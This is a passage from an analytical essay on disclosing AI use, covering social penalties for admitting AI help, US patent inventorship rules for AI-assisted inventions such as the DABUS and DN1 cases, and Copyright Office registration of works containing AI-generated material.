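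Almog then had some of the rehired workers score each other, and part of their own pay depended on the accuracy of the partner they ended up with. On average, they marked a worker down slightly more for taking the AI's advice three extra times than for getting one answer wrong. The workers' fear was therefore reasonable, at least if other evaluators behave as they did. These workers could not hide their AI use, so the penalty made them use a helpful tool less, and the employer got worse work.

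Managers' decisions depend more on the manager and the job. Reif and colleagues gave 1,746 participants a hiring task with a financial stake in the choice, and those who never used AI hired AI users less often. Coworkers may also withdraw help. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people were less willing to help colleagues who worked with AI.

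Clients seem to pay less when AI use is disclosed. Kim and colleagues found this in their two studies with real money, and mandatory disclosure on a crowdfunding platform made projects less likely to succeed.

The evidence is weakest for editors and reviewers. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a statement about AI use, on its own, changes a human reviewer's rating. The closest evidence they cite is about AI-generated text, not statements disclosing it. Human reviewers gave weak papers lower ratings when a detector found AI text in them, but they did not do this for strong papers. In another study, reviewers' decisions to accept scientific abstracts did not depend on whether AI had generated them. Authors who expect human reviewers to penalize disclosure could still be right.

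### Hiding AI use at work

Surveys that Kim and colleagues cite show that employees hesitate to tell their managers that they used AI for common tasks. These surveys probably understate the problem, because someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a researcher. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake.

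Fear of judgment appears to be a main reason writers hide their use of AI. Fang and Lee's *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* presents no new data. It sorts the causes that earlier studies suggest into three groups: how the writer used AI, how others might react, and the writer's own traits and values. One of those studies, by Zhang and colleagues, found that writers concealed AI use because of how they expected readers to judge them, while their background and personality made no significant difference. Fang and Lee also report that writers are far less likely to credit AI than a human collaborator, so some may not disclose AI use because they see it as a tool that needs no credit.

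Almog gave his freelancers a chance to act on this fear. He planned to publish on their profiles whether they had relied on AI more or less than average, and reminded them that heavy reliance might worry future employers. About 30% asked him to leave this information out, but most did not object even after the warning.

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned the use of language models and others to a more permissive one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that a detector classed 52% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. Even among reviewers who had chosen the ban and worked under it, the figure was only 59%.

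Some of the remaining reviews were probably honest work that the detector misclassified. Such errors should affect both policies about equally, so the gap of 15 percentage points is better evidence than either figure alone. The ban changed what many reviewers did, but others apparently used AI anyway. Reviewing papers is unpaid and anonymous, so employees whose managers know them may behave differently.

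### When AI use brings prestige

Frequent AI users in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment punished heavy AI use less harshly. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. They say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads.

For some work, the penalty for admitting AI use has already reversed. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that when Reif and colleagues asked about a digital task that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared and evaluators thought AI users slightly better suited to the job. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of Indian job advertisements in which jobs requiring AI skills offered higher wages. An applicant for such a job gains by mentioning AI use, and might gain more by exaggerating it.

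Companies that sell AI have the same incentive on a larger scale. When an AI laboratory credits its model with a mathematical proof, the proof advertises the model. The advertisement is weaker if people chose the approach or supplied the key idea, so the laboratory has a reason to understate what they did. A rule that only requires people to disclose AI use would not catch this, because the laboratory would gladly disclose it. A company can also gain from both kinds of misreporting at once, as when a drug developer promotes its AI to investors but leaves it out of its patents.

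## What happens to a patent applicant who says the AI had the idea?

A drug developer that credits its AI to investors has good reason to leave it out of a patent application. USPTO examiners are supposed to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. When an application lists only people, examiners generally presume that those people are the true inventors and don't ask how much of the idea came from a model.

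Stephen Thaler, who builds AI systems, applied for patents on a "neural flame" and a "fractal container" and listed his AI system DABUS as the inventor, saying it had conceived both without human help. The patent office treated the applications as incomplete because they named no human inventor. Thaler sued, and a district court in Virginia sided with the office, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2022 he lost again at the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. It held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act describes inventors as "individuals". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

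In his petition to the Supreme Court, which the Fed Circuit Blog quotes, Thaler stressed that nobody disputed DABUS's role. The case was about who may be an inventor, so no court had to test whether DABUS had really worked alone. The Federal Circuit also left open what happens to inventions that people make with AI's help, which are far more common.

### What counts as having the idea

The patent office first issued guidance on those inventions in February 2024 and replaced it in November 2025. Under both versions, a person had to have done enough, but the office measured this differently in each.

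In 2024 the US patent office borrowed the test courts use to decide which collaborators are joint inventors, known as the Pannu factors after a 1998 case. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what the field already knows. The law professor Arti Rai describes in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* how the office applied the test to people working with AI. Giving the AI a problem might not be enough, but writing a prompt that drew out a particular solution could be, as could improving on the AI's output or designing an AI system to solve that specific problem. In one of the office's examples, two chemists took an AI-generated structure for a cancer drug and improved it in the laboratory, and the office concluded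 that they were proper inventors.

The 2025 guidance withdrew all of this. The USPTO reasoned that the Pannu factors compare people, and an AI is not a person. When one person works with an AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. Conception requires "a particular solution to the problem at hand", not just a goal or a research plan. The person must know every feature the patent claims, clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research. They must also be able to describe it precisely, because otherwise they could not later prove that they had it in mind.

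To conceive an invention, a chemist who wants to block a certain protein must settle on a particular molecule for that purpose, but need not know whether it will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit held that company scientists had conceived the use of the drug AZT against HIV before government researchers confirmed its effect on the virus, so the government researchers were not inventors. Likewise, if a person chooses the molecule and a model predicts that it will work, the person is the sole inventor.

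The USPTO treats AI as laboratory equipment even when the model suggests the molecule. Courts have long allowed inventors to use other people's ideas and help without sharing the credit, and the USPTO extends this to AI, which may "generate ideas" and still be a tool. But it describes AI as a tool of the human inventor who conceived the invention, which assumes that a human did conceive it.

The new test is stricter for someone who works alone with an AI. In 2024 a significant contribution could be enough, but now that person must have the complete idea. The test is still easy to pass in practice, because the examiner starts by presuming that the applicant meets it.

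The 2024 guidance required little more disclosure, since applicants had to come forward only if they knew something that would, on its face, defeat their own claim to inventorship. Rai observes that few people would file an application that disclosed grounds for rejecting it, and the patent office expected that applicants would rarely need to submit anything. Examiners could ask questions if they had reason to doubt the named inventors, but Rai wonders whether they would have had the time or inclination.

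The 2025 USPTO guidance requires some applicants to leave the AI off the US form. If a foreign application names both an AI and a person, an applicant who then files in the United States must list only the person to keep the earlier filing date. If the foreign application names only an AI, the USPTO will not accept the earlier date.

### What drug companies put in their patents

Rai studied how often companies mention AI in patents on drugs that they probably used AI to find. Patents rarely show whether AI was used, so Rai's team started from the companies. In August 2023, PitchBook, a market database, listed 190 companies under AI-powered drug discovery and 408 under drug discovery with AI and machine learning, or 508 in all after accounting for overlap. The team kept those with at least three patents. Most of these clearly found drugs by several methods, so the team narrowed the list to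 the 28 whose marketing suggested that they relied on AI alone. It then added 12 companies that a 2022 review had identified as built around AI and having drugs in clinical trials, for a total of 40.

The team then collected these companies' US patents and excluded those on AI systems and other software. As of December 2023, that left 135 patents on things AI may have helped to discover, mostly molecules but also new uses and formulations of drugs. Only 4 of the 135 mentioned AI anywhere. The patents on molecules usually went straight from a biological target to a family of molecules supposed to act on it.

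Drug patents generally contain little about how the inventors found the drug. Rai read 50 patents, drawn at random from an earlier dataset of drug-molecule patents, and found that most mentioned only the known molecules that chemists had altered to make the new one. This was still more than the AI companies provided. Rai adds that scientists already know the strengths and weaknesses of conventional methods, so they lose less when a patent omits the method used.

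The choice of companies is the weakest part of the study. Companies have a reason to exaggerate their AI in marketing. Rai accepts that some of the 40 may have done so but expects no systematic bias, which seems optimistic. If a company overstated its use of AI, it was right to leave AI out of its patents, and counting those patents makes the industry look more evasive than it is.

Patents usually take two years or more to be granted, so the companies probably filed most of these applications before the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in August 2022. They filed all of them before the patent office issued any guidance on AI and inventorship, so their silence cannot be a response to that guidance. They may have kept silent because they worried about the much older rule that an inventor must conceive the invention.

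Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, has a patent on a molecule for a lung disease, first filed in 2019, that does not describe how AI was involved. In 2024 its scientists published a paper in *Nature Biotechnology* that explained over about two pages how one AI platform had identified the target and another had generated molecules to act on it. Rai uses the paper to show that a useful account need not be long. Since the company published this account, it was not keeping its use of AI secret, but it did so where it would earn scientific credit and left the account out of the patent, where it could only raise questions.

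### Reasons for silence that have nothing to hide

On this evidence, none of the 131 silent patents is an example of concealment, because no rule required the applicants to say how they had discovered their drugs. Patent law requires them to describe the invention well enough for others to make and use it, and a chemist can make a molecule without knowing who or what first thought of it.

Companies also have a legal argument for leaving the method out. Under the Patent Act, the way an invention was made does not make it unpatentable. Congress added this provision in 1952, after the Supreme Court had disparaged inventions that seemed to come from routine work. Rai reports that several AI drug companies, including Atomwise and Generate Biomedicines, cited it when the patent office asked for comments on AI and inventorship. The main trade bodies for the drug and biotechnology industries made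 similar points. But the provision is in the section on obviousness, which requires an invention to be more than an obvious step from what the field already knows. It protects inventions that came from luck or drudgery, but applicants still need an inventor.

A related argument is that examiners who knew how an invention came about would find it obvious in hindsight and reject applications that deserved to succeed. This is better evidence of motive than the number of patents, because people who make this argument are predicting that companies would lose patents if they disclosed.

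The prediction has some basis. Patent law judges obviousness by what an ordinary worker in the field could do, and an ordinary worker with a powerful model can do more. An applicant who describes using AI may therefore lose on obviousness even if a person clearly conceived the invention. Rai (2025) thinks this risk is small as long as serious research depends on a company's own data and skills, because patent law doesn't count those against the company if it files before using them to market the invention. That argument weakens as general-purpose models need less specialist preparation.

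Andrei Iancu and David Kappos, who had both run the patent office, objected in 2024 that researchers refine their prompts many times, so recording each step would waste the time of inventors and examiners. They also warned that disclosure could cast doubt on the human inventor in any application that used AI. The first objection applies to a complete log but not to a two-page summary like Insilico's. The second is harder to answer, because a competitor's lawyers would try to raise that doubt.

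A patent gives its owner up to 20 years of exclusive rights partly in exchange for what the public learns from it, and the public learns less when an applicant doesn't mention AI's contribution. Readers who don't know that a model proposed a molecule can't ask how reliable the model was. In Rai's sample, small-molecule patents from the AI companies also contained significantly less about tests in living animals than patents from companies using conventional methods, so their readers got less evidence that the result worked as well as less information about the method.

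### Who conceived DN1?

Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported an antibiotic compound called DN1 in the journal *Cell* in 2025. They used generative models to design antibiotics without giving the models chemical fragments to start from. The models produced nearly 30 million candidate structures. The team filtered these by criteria it had set in advance, which left 22 compounds for synthesis and testing. One of them, DN1, was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. None of the researchers knew DN1's structure before the model generated it.

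If the team claimed DN1 in a US patent, a competitor could argue that no person had invented it, because the claim covers a molecule that the model supplied. A human chemist who had supplied it would very likely be an inventor. The patent office's appeal board decided in *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982) that proposing a problem does not make someone the inventor of the solution. Testing the molecule afterwards would not make the team its inventors either. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a court held that a scientist who had screened a compound and first confirmed its activity was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived the structure.

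The researchers could reply that 30 million structures, nearly all useless, are not an idea for an antibiotic, and that somebody had to recognise the one that worked. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), which concerned a compound nobody had conceived before, the board treated the researcher who identified the active structure among several as the inventor. Rai notes that in unpredictable fields such as biotechnology, courts have also held that conception is complete only when the inventor has actually made the invention. On that view, the team conceived DN1 in the laboratory, when it had the compound and knew what the compound did.

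The two arguments differ on whether a model's output counts as somebody's earlier idea. If it does, the researchers are like the scientist who only tested a known structure, but if it does not, nobody had the idea of DN1 before they did. The patent office's view that AI is a tool favours the researchers, since a tool cannot conceive anything. But the office also defines conception as forming an idea in the inventor's own mind, and someone who reads a structure off a screen has done very little to form the idea.

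The researchers probably have the better case, at least if people made the final choice among the candidates. The people who built the models might also have had a claim under the 2024 guidance, which could treat the designers of a system aimed at a specific problem as inventors, but the patent office has withdrawn that guidance.

The researchers' argument gets weaker as software does more of the choosing. In 2026 scientists at the Chinese company Tencent described ORI, a system that proposes enzyme sequences and uses test results to improve them. It produced an enzyme that stayed active at about 85°C, far above the temperatures its natural counterparts tolerate. If a system proposes, tests and selects the candidates, its operators may only have to recognise that it has finished.

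Even if a sympathetic examiner granted the patent, a court could still find it invalid. The patent office has no power to make binding rules on what makes a patent valid, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A judge could accept the office's definition of conception but reject its presumption that the applicant had met it.

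### What can go wrong later

An applicant who names people as the inventors of an AI's idea will probably get past the examiner, but the risk lasts as long as the patent. Each named inventor must sign an oath or declaration that they believe themselves to be an original inventor. Deliberately making a false one is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Applicants also owe the patent office a duty of candour, so they must tell it anything they know to be material to whether the patent should be granted. This duty comes from the office's general rules, so it still applies after the withdrawal of the 2024 guidance.

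A court can make the whole patent unenforceable if it finds a serious and deliberate breach, which lawyers call inequitable conduct. Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026) applies this to a company that knows an AI conceived its peptide, a short protein-like molecule, but names its scientists as the inventors. Sterne Kessler's *When AI Is the Inventor, the Patent Problem Starts Before Filing* similarly advises that when no human conceived a mutation, listing a person as its inventor doesn't solve that problem and adds another.

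These sanctions reach fewer applicants than they seem to, and inequitable conduct is a threat mainly to those who privately believe that the AI was the inventor. Since a Federal Circuit ruling in 2011, a challenger alleging inequitable conduct must generally prove that the applicant meant to deceive the office and that the office would have refused the patent if it had known the truth. Scientists who regard their model as a tool, as the office does, can sign the oath sincerely. If they did conceive the invention, disclosing the AI's role would not have changed the office's decision.

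A patent can also fail because it names the wrong inventors, even if nobody lied. Fortress Iron, a company that sells railings, lost two patents this way in April 2026. In 2013 its owner thought of a vertical cable railing sold as a ready-assembled panel, and an employee sketched it. The cables in the prototype rotated when workers tightened them. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control company, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress named only its owner and its own employee as inventors.

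Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, for infringement in 2021, and during the case Digger learned about Huang and Lin. Patent owners may correct an honest mistake about inventors, and Fortress added Lin. But Huang had left his job in 2016, and Fortress could not find him. A court can order a correction only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard. Fortress argued that Huang was not "concerned", because being added could only benefit him. Judge Lourie (2026), writing for the Federal Circuit in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, rejected this argument and the argument that naming one true inventor on a patent is enough. The court held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if nobody can legally correct it.

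Huang was a person whom Fortress had left out, and the case had nothing to do with AI. Within two weeks, though, Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warned patent owners to watch for inventorship problems when they use AI. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* takes the ruling to mean that a patent must name any "person or entity" that is a true inventor. If an AI could be a true inventor, any patent that left it out could never be corrected, because nobody could add the AI.

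That reading goes beyond the decision. Lourie relied on the statute's definition of joint inventors as the "individuals" who together made the invention, and *Thaler v. Vidal* had already held that an AI is not an individual. If the named person conceived the whole invention, leaving out the AI does not omit an inventor.

The ruling is more dangerous for a patent whose named inventors conceived nothing. Normally, the owner can use the correction procedure to replace people wrongly named as inventors with the right ones. But as Thomson Reuters points out, the procedure cannot supply a human inventor where none exists. The patent would then have the wrong inventors and no way to correct this, which is why Fortress lost.

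Outcomes are harder to predict for patents on ideas that people and models developed together. Two people who each come up with half of an idea are joint inventors and together hold all of it, but if a model supplies one half, that half belongs to nobody. A court would have to decide whether the person made the model's half their own by understanding and adopting it, which is the DN1 question again.

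### How likely is a challenger to find out?

Fortress shows that the truth about who invented something can come out years after an examiner has accepted the named inventors. Digger learned about the missing inventors only because Fortress sued. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other through discovery, and the law firm Steptoe suggests that defendants use it to look into inventorship. The evidence could include conversations with a chatbot. Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* reports that a court ordered OpenAI to produce chat logs in one case, and that a judge in another ruled that a defendant's use of consumer AI was not confidential enough for attorney-client privilege.

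Rai expects any competent defendant to raise inventorship if the patent owner has promoted its use of AI, whether or not the patent mentions AI. The companies in Rai's sample therefore gain the least from leaving AI out of their patents, because Rai's team found them through their marketing.

A granted patent is still hard to overturn, because courts presume it is valid and require clear and convincing evidence against it. Patents on expensive drugs are also a special case. Developing a small-molecule drug takes 10 to 15 years, and companies usually apply for the main patent before testing the drug in people. Most of the revenue comes late, when the company has already paid for the trials and makers of cheaper copies have the strongest reason to attack the patent.

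Suppose a company must spend 300 on trials for a drug that would bring in 400 if the patent held, for a profit of 100. Admitting that an AI conceived the drug forfeits the patent, so d, the payoff from disclosure, is zero. If the company hid the AI's role and the patent fell just as sales began, it would lose the 300. The break-even point is 100/(100 + 300), so hiding the AI's role is profitable on average unless the chance of losing the patent over it is above 25%.

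Lawyers still write about this kind of challenge as a future possibility. Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) tells developers of antibody drugs that challengers may argue that patents relying heavily on AI lack a proper inventor. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* predicts that the argument will become more attractive as AI systems act more independently. Until a court rules on one of these cases, companies can only guess at the probability that the calculation depends on, and most would probably guess well below 25%.

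### Secrecy, and filing abroad

A company that thinks no person conceived its invention can stay honest by not filing. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends that companies explicitly forbid patent applications on inventions an AI conceived. It also recommends that the internal forms staff use to report inventions ask only for human contributors. That prevents anyone from listing an AI by mistake, but if a company kept no other record, its patent lawyers might never learn that a model had suggested the idea. Tracking versions of AI-generated material, which Morgan Lewis also recommends, would reduce this problem.

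An unpatented invention may still be valuable as a trade secret, an option that Noonan's *AI-Generated Inventions* suggests where human conception is hard to establish. Secrecy works well for a manufacturing process that nobody outside the factory can see, but badly for a small-molecule drug, because competitors can work out the structure from the pill and drug regulators require companies to disclose a good deal. Without a patent, a drug company would have to rely mainly on the five years of protection that US law gives to the clinical data for a new small-molecule drug, which doesn't depend on who conceived the drug.

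Keeping a molecule as a trade secret also withholds more from the public than patenting it without mentioning the AI, because the patent still describes the molecule and other scientists can build on it.

Most other countries also require a human inventor, so an applicant usually can't avoid the human-contribution condition by filing abroad. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court upheld the rejection of a DABUS application in January 2025. South Africa is an exception. It registers patents without examining their substance, and in 2021 it granted Thaler one that named DABUS as the inventor.

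In Europe an applicant who is open about AI has more leeway. The European Patent Office requires a human inventor, but under its rules it does not check whether the applicant has named the right one. Thaler, who said his AI system DABUS had made the inventions, lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2023. The judges remarked that the outcome might well have been different if he had instead claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

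In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an application in which Stephen Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he had prompted his AI system, DABUS, to generate the invention. The court reasoned that no AI system currently worked without human preparation or influence, so an applicant could always identify a person who had contributed enough to be named as the inventor. A German applicant can therefore credit the AI on the form that names the inventor and still get the patent.

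## What does a copyright applicant lose by declaring AI material?

In the United States, a copyright applicant who declares AI material usually gets a registration that doesn't cover that material. How much the applicant loses depends on how much of the work's value lies in it.

In a ruling reprinted in Picker's *Copyright* (2025), a court explains that authors own copyright as soon as a work exists, even without registering, but American authors generally must register before they can sue for infringement. Courts also presume that a registered copyright is valid and that the facts on the form are true.

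Purely AI-generated material has no copyright whether or not anyone declares it, so an applicant loses no copyright by declaring it. An applicant who doesn't declare it gets a certificate that makes the whole work look protected, which may be enough to deter copiers and support demands for payment. The disclosure penalty in the break-even formula is the value of that false impression.

### What applicants have to declare

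Under the 2023 guidance, applicants must declare AI material if it is more than trivial. This threshold comes from an older rule on material by other people, under which applicants need not exclude brief quotes or short phrases. In a letter to members of Congress, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) gave a more useful test, which requires applicants to declare AI material that would qualify for copyright on its own if a person had made it. A novelist would probably have to declare a page that a model wrote, but not a corrected spelling or a suggested phrase.

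Applicants must use the Office's Standard Application, because its other forms have no field for excluding material. In one field they describe what a person created, and in another they exclude the AI material with a short phrase such as "images generated by artificial intelligence". Applicants who aren't sure what to write can state that the work contains AI material. The Office then contacts them, and sometimes explains that they don't need to exclude anything.

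The registration then covers the human part, which can include text a person wrote, a person's changes to AI output, and a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated pieces. Arranging only two or three pieces is generally not enough. A film with AI special effects still qualifies for copyright as a whole, but the effects alone do not.

Translators and film-makers have long had to exclude the earlier works they built on from their copyright claims, and the Copyright Office treats AI material in much the same way. The commercial effect is different because nobody owns an AI-generated picture that an illustrator excludes, so competitors can copy it freely, whereas somebody usually still owns the novel that a translator excludes.

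### Why a prompt is not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2023 guidance compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare supplies an idea, but the model picks the rhymes and the words. In its January 2025 report, the Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone did not give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

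The Office tested this by giving Google's Gemini a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, along with a long list of lighting and camera terms. Gemini drew the cat and the pipe but left out the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. It also supplied the cat's colouring and pose, which the prompt had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

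Some commenters on the Office's plans argued that a user who keeps prompting until the picture is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing on paint. The Office replied that each new prompt rolls the dice again, giving the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The effort doesn't count either, because US copyright protects originality, not hard work. The law professor Daniel Gervais similarly argued that choosing a picture doesn't make someone its author, giving the example of a person who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one.

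Gervais's comparison works well for one prompt and less well for hundreds, because a gallery visitor can't ask for changes to a picture. The Office partly accepts this. Some software lets users select and regenerate a single region of a picture, and the Office thinks work done this way can qualify for copyright, depending on the case.

The Office also said that it might reach a different conclusion if prompts came to control the output more closely. Image models have improved since then, but the Office defended the same position in court in January 2026. In 2024 it promised Congress that it would add AI examples to its manual for examiners, but in a September 2025 court filing, the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) still described the 2021 edition as current.

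### Four applicants who declared AI

The Office's treatment of applicants who told it about AI has ranged from outright refusal to registration of most of what they wanted.

| Work | What the applicant declared | What the Office did |
|---|---|---|
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* (applied 2018) | A machine made the picture on its own | Refused |
| *SURYAST* (applied 2021) | The applicant took a photograph, and an AI app redrew it in the style of van Gogh | Refused, but said he could seek to register the photograph separately |
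| *Rose Enigma* (registered 2023) | The artist made a drawing, and an AI system turned it into a realistic picture | Registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the picture |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* (registered 2025) | The applicant selected and arranged AI-generated pieces | Refused at first, then registered the selection and arrangement |

Stephen Thaler, who lost the patent cases over his AI system DABUS, applied for the first of these. In his note to the examiner, included in the Office's court record, *Administrative Proceedings* (2022), he stated that the picture was "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine". The examiner refused the application because of that description. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a district court upheld the refusal in 2023 and a federal appeals court did so in 2025. According to CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*,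 Thaler first maintained that the work was entirely AI-generated but later changed his argument.

The appeals court's ruling became final in March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Other appeals courts could still disagree. The case also leaves open how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had told the Office that he contributed nothing. If he had named himself as the artist, the examiner would probably have had no reason to doubt him.

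Ankit Sahni listed two authors when he applied to register *SURYAST*, according to The Fashion Law. In both his case and *Rose Enigma*, the applicant fed their own picture into an AI system. The Office registered *Rose Enigma* because the outline of the drawing, its roses and its four leaves were still clearly perceptible in the output, but it decided that Sahni's photograph was not clearly perceptible in his. Applicants can't easily predict such a judgment, which is a disadvantage of declaring AI material.

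Kent Keirsey, who made the last picture in the table, ran Invoke, a company that sells image-generation software. He generated a picture and then had the software regenerate selected parts of it, choosing among the results each time. After the first refusal, he sent the Office a time-lapse recording of this work, and the Office registered the picture in January 2025. He discusses registering his AI work in the Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).

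The recording showed that a person had made a long series of choices, which the finished picture couldn't show. But Keirsey had a commercial reason to take the trouble, because the registration was good publicity for his software. Most illustrators keep no such recording, and many would give up after a refusal.

### Did the Office examine only people who talked?

In two well-known cases, applicants did not mention AI on the form and the Office found out anyway. Weintraub's *Copyright Office Issues Guidance for Works Containing Material Generated by AI* (2023) reports that the artist Kris Kashtanova registered the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn* without disclosing that an AI application had made its images, which the Office later refused to protect. According to Conventus Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Application for Refusal to Disclaim AI Generated Elements*, the Office learned about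 the AI only after Kashtanova publicised the registration. In February 2023 the Office allowed a narrower registration that covers the text and the selection and arrangement of text and images. A month later it registered Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma* with the AI material excluded.

Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. He applied to register it that September, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The press had covered the prize widely, so the examiner asked him how he had used Midjourney and what prompts he had entered. Allen described the kinds of prompts but refused to hand over their text. He said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen one result, cleaned it up in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

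The examiner agreed that Allen's edits added creative work of his own, and offered to consider a registration limited to them. Allen refused to limit his claim, and the Office rejected the application and two appeals. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that he could probably have registered the picture if he had excluded the Midjourney image, so the problem was "of his own making".

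The limited registration would have covered only modest revisions to the picture. Anyone could still have copied the Midjourney image, which makes up most of it. *Zarya of the Dawn* lost less, because readers of a graphic novel also want the story. The share of a work's value lost under the same rule can therefore range from small to nearly all.

Calling either artist's silence concealment would be unfair, because the Office published its rule on AI in March 2023, after both had applied. Applicants already had to exclude substantial material they could not claim, but an artist could sincerely believe that he was the author of a picture made from his own prompts. Allen still argues in court that he is the author of his.

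Publicity drew the Office's attention in both cases, which fits the suspicion that it examines applicants who talk about their AI tools and overlooks those who don't. The Office receives about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants send it. Even so, before the 2023 guidance it had noticed applicants who declared no AI material on the form but named an AI tool in the work's title or acknowledgments.

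A stronger test would compare declared with undeclared AI works, but nobody has a list of the undeclared ones. The records don't identify applicants who were never found out, so the known cases can't show whether the Office missed ten such works or a hundred thousand.

Official figures give a rough idea of what applicants lose. By February 2024 the Office had examined hundreds of works containing AI material and registered well over 100. It had rejected others because applicants hadn't followed the guidance or because the work contained too little human authorship. In January 2025 it reported hundreds of registrations, and in January 2026 it reported thousands.

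At half a million applications a year, the Office would have received about 1.4 million between the guidance and the last of those figures. Even if "thousands" meant 10,000, works known to contain AI would be only about 0.7% of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues' detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI in a fifth of self-published novels on Amazon. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because many of those novelists probably never register and many registered works are photographs or music, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many applicants don't declare AI material.

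Registrations that declare AI material rose from about a hundred to thousands in two years, so many applicants evidently find that they can declare AI and still get a registration worth having.

### Allen's lawsuit

Allen sued the Office in federal court in Colorado in 2024, and in August 2025 he asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he compared his use of AI to a photographer's use of a camera, which recalls the photograph the Supreme Court protected in 1884. The Office filed its own request for judgment in January 2026. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet. Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, a page kept by a group that brings test cases over AI and intellectual property, lists these filings but no decision.

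If Allen wins, people who make pictures by careful prompting could declare their use of AI and lose much less. If he loses, a court ruling will support the Office's view that they own only their edits.

The comparison with a camera is partly sound, since a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running doesn't choose the animal's pose either. The Office answers that the photographer chooses the angle, position and exposure, which determine much of the picture. Allen's lawyers would have to show that his 624 rounds of prompting also determined much of his image, and he weakened that case by refusing to show the Office the prompts.

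### When a false application undoes a registration

The Copyright Office can cancel a registration if it learns that an applicant left out essential information. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court may also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth.

The Supreme Court explained "knowingly" in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric design company, had won a jury verdict that H&M copied one of its patterns. H&M argued that the registration was invalid because Unicolors had registered 31 designs in one application, which the rules did not allow. The Ninth Circuit held in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, LP* (2020) that the trial judge should have asked the Copyright Office whether it would have refused the application. The Supreme Court rejected the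 appeals court's view of what counts as knowledge, holding that an inaccuracy invalidates a registration only if the applicant "was actually aware of, or willfully blind to" it. The Court also held that an honest mistake about the law is an excuse, just as a mistake about the facts is.

An applicant who sincerely believes that a prompted picture is entirely his own work is therefore safe from section 411(b), even if he is wrong, but one who read the guidance and left the AI out is not. Similarly, in patent law, the charge of inequitable conduct mainly threatens people who privately believe that the AI was the inventor. Protecting honest mistakes also makes deliberate silence harder to punish, because the other side has to prove what the applicant knew. Saved prompts or a lawyer's email explaining the guidance would help prove it.

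It is harder to tell whether the Office would have refused in AI cases. The owner of a comic could argue that the Office would have written back and then registered the text and arrangement. An opponent could point to Allen, whose application the Office refused because he would not exclude the AI image. The answer may depend on how the court phrases the question. In the September 2025 filing, which came from a dispute about ownership and not AI, the Office told a court that if it had known a company did not own the art it was registering, it would have made inquiries and then refused.

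There seems to be no decision yet that invalidated a registration over undisclosed AI use. The nearest parallel is *Oliver v. Meow Wolf, Inc et al* (2023), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico invalidated an artist's registration. According to the government's brief in the Allen case, the artist had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. The same reasoning would apply if a court treated a model's contribution like another person's.

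As with patents, these challenges mostly arise when an owner sues. Suppose a picture earns its owner 100 if others believe that copyright covers all of it, and 30 if they know it covers only the owner's edits. An owner who hides the AI material and is found out earns only 30 and loses 50 on a failed lawsuit, so hiding it earns more on average unless the chance of discovery is above 70/120, or 58%. That chance could easily be high enough for an owner who sues a well-funded company, but it is almost zero for one who never sues.

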